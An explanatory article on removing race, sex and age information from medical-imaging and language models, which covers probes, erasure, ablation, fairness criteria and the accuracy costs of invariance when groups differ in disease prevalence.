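# Removing race, sex and other sensitive attributes from AI models when they carry information about the task

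## What it means to remove an attribute from a model

Attribute removal techniques alter a machine-learning model so that a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, no longer shows in its internal workings or no longer affects its output. Researchers call such a characteristic a sensitive attribute, meaning the model should neither use nor reveal it. The techniques began in research on discrimination by automated decisions and are now used on medical images, hiring tools and language models. Medicine is a good test of them because a patient's age, sex or race is often statistically related to the disease the model must detect.

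### From an X-ray to a prediction

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) studied a typical classifier, a neural network they trained on 76,205 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection to detect 14 conditions, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The network takes in a scan as a grid of pixel values and transforms it layer by layer. The second-to-last layer outputs 1,024 numbers, which are called the scan's representation, or embedding. To predict effusion, the final layer, called the prediction layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. It uses the same 1,024 numbers for all 14 conditions, with a separate set of weights for each.

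In standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), an algorithm adjusts all the model's weights to lower the average prediction error on the training scans. This objective does not explicitly encourage or discourage the use of race or sex. Studies of removal methods usually use a model trained this way as their baseline.

The usual measure of how well a score separates two classes is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023, *Classification*). Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a classifier gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three patients with an effusion, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two patients without one. There are six ways to pair a patient who has an effusion with one who doesn't, and the patient with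 the effusion scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. The classifier that Glocker and colleagues trained reached 0.87 for effusion.

A clinic that wants a yes-or-no answer must also pick a threshold above which a scan counts as positive. The true-positive rate is the share of ill patients above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients above it.

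### Probes

Researchers check whether the 1,024 numbers also contain the patient's race by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the representations while the original network stays fixed. The better the probe predicts the attribute, the higher the attribute's decodability.

A linear probe, like the prediction layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can also pick up patterns that no weighted sum captures. For example, one of the numbers might always be 5 for women, but 0 for half of men and 10 for the other half. A linear probe can use this number only as "higher means male" or "higher means female", and either rule has an AUROC of 0.5. A nonlinear probe can learn that 5 means female and anything else means male, which classifies everyone correctly.

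The linear probe fails in that example because both groups average 5. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that, in general, a linear predictor of an attribute can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same in every group. They call this property linear guardedness.

A more powerful probe is not always better, because it can memorise. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), describes an experiment in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels as well as real ones. Nonlinear probes tended to show a smaller gap in performance between the two tasks than linear probes did, so some of their apparent success came from the probe rather than the representation.

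### Encoding an attribute and using it

A high score on a race probe does not prove that the diagnosis depends on race. Glocker and colleagues froze their disease classifier, replaced its prediction layer with a new one, and trained only that layer to predict race. The new layer distinguished Black patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.78. They repeated the test with a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and the AUROC was again 0.78. That network could not have learned to extract race from medical images, because it had never processed one. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67.

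The raw scan contains traces of race, and many of them survive almost any transformation of the scan. The probe's weights pick out these traces, but the disease layer has its own weights, which may well not use them. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found something similar in language models, where probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. So decodability shows that a model encodes an attribute, but not whether the model uses it. When Glocker and colleagues inspected their own classifier more closely, they found no strong evidence that it used race, though they warn that their methods could miss weak links.

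Testing whether a model uses an attribute requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes erasing the attribute from the model's representation and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. If the predictions stay the same, the model was not relying on the erased information. A change is harder to interpret when the attribute and the task share features, because erasure then also removes task information, and accuracy would fall even if the model did not use the attribute itself.

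### Leaving out, erasing, ablating

People use "removal" for three different operations. The simplest is to leave the attribute out of the inputs, for example by deleting the race column from patient records before training. This does little when other inputs reveal the attribute.

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from nursing notes from a Boston hospital and a New York one, then trained models to predict each patient's self-reported race from the remaining text. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the New York notes. A group of 42 physicians could not accurately identify race from the same redacted text. Some of the words that helped predict race were names of illnesses more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell anaemia, asthma and diabetes. Others,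 such as mentions of bruising and redness, were associated with White patients for no good clinical reason.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe such information as a redundant encoding and note that the individual cues can be very weak. Weak cues add up quickly. A cue whose average differs between two groups by a tenth of a standard deviation predicts group membership with an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. If the cues are independent and normally distributed, a hundred of them together give 0.76, and four hundred give 0.92. Neural networks can predict race from a chest X-ray, which has far more pixels than that and no race column to delete.

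Erasure changes the representation itself so that a stated class of readers can no longer predict the attribute from it. For example, a hospital might apply a fixed formula to every list of 1,024 numbers so that the average list is the same for men and women. No linear reader can then predict a patient's sex better than a constant guess, by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues. A nonlinear reader still might, as with the number that was always 5 for women, so any claim of erasure must specify which readers it covers. Other methods erase the attribute during training. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained a network alongside a second one, the adversary, which learns to predict the attribute from the representation. The training objective favours representations on which the adversary does badly.

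Ablation works inside a running model. The researcher finds a component or direction that tracks the attribute, then deletes it or fixes its value while the model processes each input, and leaves the rest of the model alone. Two common versions, according to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), set the component to zero or to its average over the training data. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used a gentler variant on language models that screen job applicants. At each layer they averaged the model's activations (its internal numbers) over texts about one racial group, did the same for the other group, and took the rescaled difference as a race direction, a vector u of length 1. They also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The edit then moves every new activation v to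 that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The formula deletes the direction when b = 0. Karvonen and Marks tried deletion first, and some models could no longer produce valid answers.

Erasure and ablation can use nearly the same arithmetic, but they have different tests of success. An eraser works if a newly trained probe can't predict the attribute from its output, while an ablation works if the model's answers stop depending on the attribute, even if a probe can still detect it.

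### Fairness criteria and invariance

Researchers judge the results against a few definitions, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have chest X-rays, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women have an effusion.

Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, for example when a classifier flags 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Equalized odds requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. A classifier meets it if it flags 80% of the ill people in each group (32 of 40 men and 16 of 20 women) and 10% of the healthy people in each group (6 of 60 men and 8 of 80 women). This classifier flags 38 men and 24 women in total, so it violates demographic parity. The two criteria typically conflict when one group is ill more often than another. Calibration by group means that a predicted risk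 is accurate within each group. If 50 men and 30 women receive a predicted risk of 20%, then 10 of those men and 6 of those women have the condition.

Unlike these criteria, which concern predictions, invariance concerns the representation. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, distinguish two forms of it. Under marginal invariance, the representation has the same distribution in every group. If any region in the space of possible representations contains 25 of the 100 men's scans, it also contains 25 of the 100 women's. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among patients with the same diagnosis. A region might then contain scans from 20 of the 40 ill men and 10 of the 20 ill women, and from 6 of the 60 healthy men and 8 of the 80 healthy women. That is 26 men and 18 women in total, so a scan's presence in the region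 is still weak evidence that the patient is male, but only because it is evidence of an effusion, which more of the men have.

The prediction layer computes its output only from the representation. Parikh and colleagues show that marginal invariance therefore guarantees demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds, as long as the same threshold applies to everyone. The reverse does not hold, since demographic parity requires only equal rates of positive predictions at one threshold, while marginal invariance requires the whole distribution of the representation to match across groups. Linear guardedness is also much weaker than marginal invariance, because it equalises only the averages.

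### Why anyone removes an attribute

The idea of removing an attribute from a representation goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013). To make decisions fair, they proposed that an impartial party convert people's records into sanitised representations, from which a vendor could build any classifier. Their method assigns each person to a set of prototypes with certain probabilities, and training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties. The first grows when the two groups are assigned to the prototypes at different rates, the second when the prototypes describe the original record badly, and the third when predictions of the outcome are wrong. Training should therefore remove group membership from the representation while keeping as much other information as possible.

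Privacy is another reason to remove an attribute. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider hospitals that share X-ray embeddings instead of images so that others can train models for an agreed diagnosis. A participating hospital that knows a sensitive fact about its own patients could train a probe to predict that fact from their embeddings, then apply the probe to other hospitals' patients. In the paper's example, the fact is whether a patient has a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment.

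Other researchers want models to be robust. A model may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists several reported cases, including a system that diagnosed hip fractures mostly from patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray, and a melanoma detector that responded to surgeons' pen marks on the skin. Race and sex can also be shortcuts.

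These aims may require different kinds of removal. If a classifier's embeddings encode race but its prediction layer doesn't use it, the decisions may be fair and may not rely on race as a shortcut, but anyone who obtains the embeddings can still train a probe to predict race from them. Working on the output can therefore be enough for fairness, but protecting privacy requires dealing with everything that is released, including any embeddings.

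Hiding a patient's sensitive attributes and hiding whether the patient was in the training set are separate privacy goals. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased linearly decodable sex, race and age from chest X-ray embeddings and trained small classifiers on the result. The erasure narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often the classifiers called ill patients healthy, but it did not change how easily an attacker could work out whether a given patient had been in the training set. That risk depended mainly on the size of the classifier, how long it was trained, and how unusual the patient was.

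### When the attribute carries information about the task

Zemel and colleagues' plan to remove group membership and keep all other information works smoothly only if the two can be separated. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) restates the plan as two requirements, that removal be effective and that it not harm performance on the task, and proves that they cannot both be met when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

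Suppose the representation of each of the 100 men and 100 women is a single number, 1 for a patient with an effusion and 0 for a patient without. The diagnoses are perfect, and the number contains nothing about sex apart from the diagnosis. Yet 40 of the men and only 20 of the women have a 1, so a probe for sex reaches an AUROC of 0.60. To bring the probe down to 0.5, an eraser must make 1s equally common in both groups, which gives at least 20 of the 200 patients the wrong diagnosis.

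## How race and sex come to carry information about a diagnosis

In the example above, a correct diagnosis alone revealed something about a patient's sex, because effusions were twice as common among the men. A patient's group can also carry information about a diagnosis for reasons other than unequal rates of disease. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal scheme that covers several of these.

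The scheme sorts the features of an image by their cause. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the disease causes the look of the lesion, while the patient's race may show in the pigment of the surrounding skin. The scheme also separates the disease a patient really has from the label in the dataset, since labels can be wrong. Jones and colleagues call a dataset unbiased if the attribute features add nothing to a prediction that already uses the disease features:

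P(Y | X_Z) = P(Y | X_Z, X_A)

Y is the label, X_Z the disease features and X_A the attribute features. The equality can fail because the disease is more common in one group (a prevalence difference), because it looks different in that group (a presentation difference), or because doctors label it differently there (an annotation difference). Differences in how hospitals take the images can also make it fail.

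### Prevalence, presentation, annotation and acquisition

In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, 40 men and 20 women have an effusion. A faint shadow that is three times as likely in patients with an effusion as in patients without one would triple the odds of an effusion, from 40:60 to 120:60 for a man and from 20:80 to 60:80 for a woman. His risk would then be 67% and hers 43%. If the scan instead showed an unmistakable effusion, with features a hundred times as likely in patients with an effusion as in patients without one, the risks would be 99% and 96%. So knowing the patient's sex helps mostly when the image is ambiguous.

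Whether a model should use a difference in prevalence between groups depends on what causes the difference. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, give breast cancer as a case where using it is legitimate, because the disease is much rarer in men. In other datasets, the difference may reflect who could get an appointment or which patients a hospital included, so it might not hold elsewhere.

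Disease can look different between groups because of anatomy. The shadow of the breast may hide diseased lung, according to the review *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), and radiologists often examine the base of the lungs less effectively in women for this reason. Petersen and colleagues argue that a model should be less confident when a patient's tissue obscures the image, so it is legitimate for the model to represent this difference. Disease can also look different because of care. If doctors systematically diagnose one group later, as in an example from Jones and colleagues, its disease will look more advanced on the scans. A model trained on those scans will have had few early cases from that group, and may miss the group's early signs of disease.

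Differences in how groups are annotated are usually less justified. Software extracts the labels of many large X-ray collections from radiologists' written reports, and it makes mistakes. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) cites reports that a common tool turned "no change from previous" into "no finding", whatever the previous scan showed. If one group has more follow-up scans than another, more of its ill patients will be labelled healthy, and a model trained in the standard way will reproduce the error. Testing may not expose the error, because the test labels come from the same software. Some annotation differences are legitimate, though. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) points to established reference values for heart scans that depend on age,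 so the same measurement can be normal at 80 and a warning sign at 30.

The three-part scheme leaves out one route, which is how the image is acquired. When a patient can stand, radiographers usually take the X-ray from back to front, but they usually X-ray a bedridden patient from front to back with a portable machine. The two kinds of image look different, so a model can tell them apart and use the type of image to predict how ill the patient is. If one group more often reaches hospital as an emergency, the type of image also predicts whether a patient belongs to that group.

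Signs of treatment can also carry information about a diagnosis. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined classifiers for pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around the lung. In two public datasets, the classifiers were more likely to rate patients healthy if they had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. A drain means that a doctor has already found the problem, so such classifiers tend to miss untreated patients. Cues like these are almost always spurious, because a hospital's equipment and habits can change while its patients' condition stays the same.

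Jones and colleagues assume that all the differences are spurious, both in their proof about removal and in the training runs that tested it. They add that in practice a medical expert has to examine the causes of each difference, because an association that is not spurious may be information that a model should use.

### Predicting race from an X-ray

Neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, although radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict from chest X-rays whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The X-rays came from about 209,000 patients in three collections: CheXpert, the public MIMIC-CXR collection from a Boston hospital, and a private one from Emory University. AUROCs for identifying Black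 patients were 0.94 to 0.99 when the training and test scans came from the same collection, and 0.96 to 0.98 when they came from different ones. Networks trained on other kinds of image had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 480 chest X-rays to compare three radiologists, who had more than ten years' experience, with a linear probe on a frozen model that had not been trained to predict demographics. The probe identified the patients' demographics better than the radiologists did.

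Gichoya and colleagues looked for the source of the signal in two ways. They tried to predict race from a suspected factor alone. They also removed the factor from the images, or kept only images without it, and checked whether a network could still predict race.

| Suspected source | What the model received | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Body-mass index alone (CheXpert) | 0.55 |
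| Disease | Diagnosis labels alone (MIMIC-CXR; CheXpert) | 0.61; 0.57 |
| Breast density | Density and age alone (Emory mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Several factors together | Age, sex, disease and body build (Emory) | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped (MIMIC-CXR; CheXpert) | 0.96; 0.94 |
| Visible disease | Only X-rays labelled "no finding" (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.94 |

No factor came close to the images on its own, and the networks managed well without bone density or visible disease.

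The racial information was also hard to remove. AUROC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and the networks did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. Noise lowered AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. In most cases the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of an image as from the whole. After the team applied a filter that keeps fine texture and discards broad shapes, its radiologists could no longer recognise the images as X-rays, but networks still predicted race from them. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that removing racial information from medical images might be impossible.

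One of their results fits less well with the rest. When they trained a network on MIMIC-CXR data with the same distribution of diseases in each group, the AUROC fell to 0.75. The article does not explain the drop. A smaller training set could account for some of it. Disease may also contribute more than the labels suggest, since a label such as "effusion" omits how severe the effusion is and what treatment the patient has had.

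### How much confounders explain

Testing factors one at a time, or a few together, does not rule out the combined effect of many weak ones. Duffy and colleagues studied this possibility in echocardiograms, ultrasound videos of the heart. They trained a network on videos of 99,909 patients at Stanford and tested it there and at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. It predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.93 at Stanford and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. It predicted race less well, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai, depending on the racial group. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart reached no more than 0.60 for race.

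Duffy and colleagues next built datasets that deliberately tied race to sex or to age. At a bias of 80% for sex, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. Across these datasets, the AUROC for predicting race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. A high AUROC is expected when race is strongly tied to sex, because at a bias of 100% "White" and "male" pick out the same patients, and a network that recognises sex can predict race from that alone. When they instead varied the racial mix and used the network to predict sex, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. So sex was a useful cue to race in these videos, but race added almost nothing to the prediction of sex.

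Real imbalances are much smaller. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so even identifying every patient's sex correctly would separate the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.52 (0.5 plus half the difference between the two proportions). Disease rates differ more. Chronic kidney disease was on record for 41% of the videos of Black patients and 25% of the videos of White patients, so identifying that one disease perfectly would give an AUROC of 0.58. A simple model given only a list of each patient's diseases separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai video network.

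Confounders of this kind could therefore explain most of the weak signal in heart ultrasound, but they do not explain the signal in X-rays, where a comparable list of patient facts scored 0.65 and the images scored more than 0.95.

Some of the remainder comes from the way hospitals take and process X-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that how patients are positioned and how closely the image frames the chest influence race prediction. Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that image acquisition played a role, because every patient in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same process at the same locations, "presumably independently of race", and because race prediction remained accurate when all the training images came from one type of equipment or one hospital site. But positioning and framing can still differ between patients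 at a single hospital.

Lotter also found that correcting for the acquisition settings reduced underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), defines underdiagnosis as falsely declaring a patient healthy, and had already reported more of it among Black and female patients than among White and male ones. Lotter's correction targeted a non-biological cause of this disparity and didn't require removing race from the model's representation.

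*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes the differences between two sets of X-rays in words. Its developers trained a network on 5,000 X-rays each from White, Asian and Black patients, and found that it underdiagnosed Asian patients relative to White ones. After comparing the Asian and White patients' images, they attributed race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. Verbal descriptions of two groups are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. The way X-rays are acquired explains part of their racial signal, but nobody has yet shown how much or identified the features behind the rest.

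### Breast tissue and the gap between men and women

Breast tissue absorbs X-rays and can leave the lungs behind it underexposed. Some researchers thought this explained why chest X-ray classifiers were often less accurate for women. Weng and colleagues tested the idea on CheXpert and on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used one scan per patient and trained a separate classifier for each disease on data that included no women, half women or only women. The test sets were always half women.

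A shortage of women in the training data doesn't explain the gap for most of the diseases, because the classifiers didn't consistently do better on whichever sex made up the majority. NIH classifiers for pneumothorax did better on men whatever the training mix, even when trained only on women. On CheXpert, the classifiers did better on women. Anatomy is also a poor explanation, since women's anatomy doesn't change between two hospitals but the direction of the gap did.

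Weng and colleagues then cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes and the gap remained. Finally, they tested the pneumothorax classifiers trained on each collection on images from the other. Large gaps appeared only on the NIH test images, regardless of which collection the classifier was trained on. This suggests that the large gaps come from the NIH scans or their labels rather than from something the classifiers learned.

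Cropping is an imprecise test because it also removes the base of the lungs. Still, the three results agree, and Weng and colleagues conclude that unknown features of the datasets contribute more to the gaps than physiology does. They found signs of frequent label errors, especially in the NIH collection. The chest drains in *Slicing Through Bias* are another possible cause.

Sex is still easy to detect. In the CheXpert embeddings that Askari and Golnari studied, linear probes predicted sex with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.98 and 1.00, depending on the model that produced the embeddings, and race with AUROCs of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78. A model can therefore encode a patient's sex almost perfectly even when the gap in its accuracy between men and women has some other cause.

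### Whether diagnostic models use what they encode

Jones and colleagues expect any of the three differences they describe to make a classifier rely on the attribute under standard training. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of" their ability to recognise race, but they did not test this. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their own disease classifier did so. According to Weng and colleagues, Glocker and colleagues also warned that comparisons between groups must account for differences in age and disease before anyone blames the model.

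In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much classifiers rely on patient attributes. They took frozen embeddings of 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and studied 24 attributes, including 20 diseases from the patients' hospital records. For each attribute, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the embedding from the attribute, then subtracted the prediction. For sex, this removes the difference between the average man's embedding and the average woman's. They then trained a new linear classifier on the resulting embeddings and measured how much its AUROC fell. They repeated this for ten findings, such as effusion and an enlarged heart, and for six models.

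They also used the odds ratio to measure how strongly each attribute was associated with each finding. In the running example, the odds of an effusion are 40:60 for men and 20:80 for women, so the odds ratio is 2.7 and its natural logarithm is 0.98. A logarithm of 0 means no association.

| Attribute | Probe's AUROC for the attribute | Average size of the log odds ratio | Fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
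|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Age | not comparable | 0.23 | 0.012 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.94 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, but removing it barely reduced performance. Removing heart failure, which was harder to decode, reduced performance the most. Across all 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model, the odds ratio explained about half of the variation in how much performance fell. Adding how well a probe could decode the attribute explained less than one percentage point more.

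This broadly supports the causal scheme, since the classifiers depended most on attributes that were associated with the findings. Race fits less well, because its average association with the findings was about as strong as that of age, yet removing age reduced performance eight times as much as removing race. Kim and colleagues explain that the association with race was concentrated in a few findings and came largely through other diseases. If heart failure is more common in one racial group, and the embedding already contains signs of heart failure, race adds little information.

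Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after removing each attribute, so a small loss in performance shows that a classifier could do without the attribute, but the original may still have used it. The removal was also linear. A small neural network could still predict sex and race from the altered embeddings, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91, so a nonlinear classifier might use the information that remained. However, when the team erased five of the attributes with a nonlinear method, their ranking did not change, with sex and race still mattering least. These results come from frozen models with a linear prediction layer, whereas hospitals often fine-tune the whole network.

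The models relied little on race but still performed unequally across racial groups. For each finding, Kim and colleagues compared the AUROCs of White, Black, Asian and other patients, and the best and worst groups differed by 0.069 on average. In the six models where they subtracted race, the gap narrowed only from 0.071 to 0.070. Subtracting heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, because losing cardiac information hurt some groups more than others. Part of the gap is probably noise from the smaller groups, since the groups' AUROCs averaged over all findings ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

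The groups differed more when the classifiers gave yes-or-no answers. False-positive rates differed by 0.14 to 0.17 between racial groups and between age groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), whose test data included 125,992 chest X-rays, likewise finds such differences at the decision threshold shared by all groups.

### Race and sex as causes

In the causal scheme, the same arrow runs from any attribute to the features it causes, but it means different things for sex and for race. For sex, it stands for known biology. Sex affects the size of organs, the amount of breast tissue and the risk of many diseases, and Duffy and colleagues note that differences between men's and women's hearts on ultrasound are well established. Social differences between the sexes, such as in smoking, work or how soon a doctor orders a scan, also affect images. Petersen and colleagues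 drew a simplified diagram of the paths from a patient's sex at birth to a medical image, and asked which of them a disease classifier should ignore. The answer depends on the diagnosis, because a path that is misleading for one can be essential for another.

Race has no comparable direct effect on the lungs or heart. Gichoya and colleagues define it as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies, and they note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Duffy and colleagues point out that racial categories have also changed over time and from place to place. Standard ultrasound measurements of the heart barely differ between racial groups. Race is a rough stand-in for other causes that do act on the body. Ancestry affects the risk of some inherited diseases, such as sickle cell anaemia. Housing and work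 affect what people breathe, and access to care affects how far a disease has advanced by the time of the first scan.

Sex is "partly causally relevant" to a diagnosis when it causes some of the association between the two, and medical care, habits and the make-up of the dataset produce the rest. Removing all information about sex from a model may therefore remove biological information needed for the diagnosis. For example, a heart of a given size can be normal for a man but enlarged for a woman.

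Race carries information about a diagnosis because some of the causes behind the category are relevant to it. A model would do better to use those causes directly, because the category is a poor guide to any one patient. Chronic kidney disease was more common in the Cedars-Sinai videos of Black patients, but 59% of those videos came from patients without it. Critics often make the same objection to clinical formulas that include race. Petersen and colleagues suggest that a network free to encode demographic differences might learn the physical features that matter for a task, without having to rely on social categories such as race and gender.

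Such a network would still carry some information about race, for the same reason that a correct diagnosis of effusion gave some information about a patient's sex. At Cedars-Sinai, heart failure was recorded for 53% of the videos of Black patients and 44% of those of White patients.

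## What invariance must give up when groups differ

Marginal invariance forbids a representation from carrying any information about race or sex, even what a correct diagnosis reveals. Class-conditional invariance allows only the information that a correct diagnosis reveals. Both have drawbacks when groups differ, and most of these follow from simple arithmetic.

### From representations to predictions

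Let z be a patient's representation, a the patient's group and y the true diagnosis. A classifier with one threshold for everyone flags a patient exactly when z falls in a region that is the same for every group.

This is why marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity and class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds, as Petersen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 and Parikh and colleagues restate in the paper's 2026 successor. Under marginal invariance, the region contains the same share of each group, so each group receives flags at the same rate:

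p(z | a) = p(z) for every group ⇒ P(flag | a) = P(flag)

Under class-conditional invariance, the region contains the same share of each group's ill patients and the same share of each group's healthy patients, so both error rates match:

p(z | y, a) = p(z | y) for every group ⇒ P(flag | y, a) = P(flag | y)

Real representations are never exactly invariant, but McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) proved in *Provably Fair Representations* that the accuracy of the best possible probe still limits how far flag rates can differ between groups. If that probe misclassifies 40% of men and 40% of women, no classifier built on the representation can flag men and women at rates more than 20 points apart. A classifier's flags can be used as guesses about sex, so a larger gap would produce a probe more accurate than the best possible one, which is impossible. Researchers can't be sure of this limit in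 practice, because a more accurate probe may exist than any they have tried.

### The bound on error rates

When one group is ill more often than another, a model that satisfies demographic parity must make errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

The proof is short. Suppose a share π of a group is ill and the classifier flags a share q of it. If q is larger than π, at least q − π of the group must be healthy people with a flag. If q is smaller, at least π − q must be ill people without one. Either way, the group's error rate e is at least |q − π|. Demographic parity makes q the same in both groups, so

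e₁ + e₂ ≥ |q − π₁| + |q − π₂| ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

So at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference. If the flag rates differ slightly, the bound falls by that gap.

Parikh and colleagues also credit the bound to *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019). That paper describes a further "cost of mistrust": a decision-maker who receives only cleaned data may face a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than one who receives the original data and can be trusted to use it fairly.

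If a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, an invariant classifier's error rates in the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if it is given perfect information about who is ill. The table shows the best such a classifier can do for 100 people in each group.

| Share flagged in both groups | Ill people missed in the first group | Healthy people flagged in the second group | Sum of error rates |
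|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 30 | 0 of 90 | 20 points |
| 20% | 10 of 30 | 10 of 90 | 20 points |
| 30% | 0 of 30 | 20 of 90 | 20 points |

Flagging 10% of both groups allows perfect accuracy in the second group but misses at least two thirds of the ill people in the first. Flagging 30% of both can find everyone who is ill, but it then raises 20 false alarms in the second group. Rates below 10% or above 30% increase the two groups' combined errors.

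Zhao and Gordon point out that the bound does not depend on the size of the groups. If the second group makes up a tenth of all patients, flagging 30% of each group gives an overall error rate of 2%, although a fifth of the second group gets the wrong result. A training method that minimises average error under demographic parity would produce this result, with all the errors in the minority group.

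Under parity, the bound requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 20 points; it doesn't add 20 points to the errors a classifier already makes. If a classifier is wrong about 15% of each group, its error rates already sum to 30 points, so the bound alone does not show that parity would make it worse.

### Equal error rates need unequal flag rates

Now suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds by flagging 80% of the ill people and 10% of the healthy people in each group. It flags 31 of 100 people in the first group (24 ill and 7 healthy) and 17 of 100 in the second (8 ill and 9 healthy). McNamara (2019), in *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, gives the general formula:

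difference in flag rates = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × difference in prevalence

Here the groups' flag rates differ by 0.7 × 20, or 14 points, but marginal invariance requires them to be equal. When prevalence differs, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds can meet this requirement only if its true-positive and false-positive rates are the same, which means it flags healthy people as often as ill ones. So no useful classifier can satisfy both marginal invariance and equalized odds when prevalence differs.

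Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the same for whole representations. If a representation satisfies both kinds of invariance and prevalence differs, its distribution is the same for ill and healthy patients, so it contains no information about the disease. They also prove a version for near misses. For a yes-or-no decision,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ (gap in flag rates + gap in error rates) / difference in prevalence

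where the gap in error rates is the larger of the gaps in the true-positive and false-positive rates. In the example, a classifier that achieves 0.7 on the left-hand side with equal flag rates must have a gap of at least 14 points in one of those two rates.

Marginal invariance also conflicts with calibration by group. If predicted risks are accurate within each group, they average 30% in the first group and 10% in the second, but marginal invariance requires the same average in both. If that average is 20%, the model underestimates the first group's average risk by 10 points and overestimates the second's by 10 points.

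The problem grows with the number of diagnoses. Petersen and colleagues simulated patients with several diseases whose prevalence differed between two groups, and guessed each patient's group from the correct diagnoses alone. The guesses became more accurate as the number of diseases increased. A representation that serves many diagnoses, like the one for 14 conditions in CheXpert, would therefore have to hide more to be marginally invariant.

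### What class-conditional invariance costs

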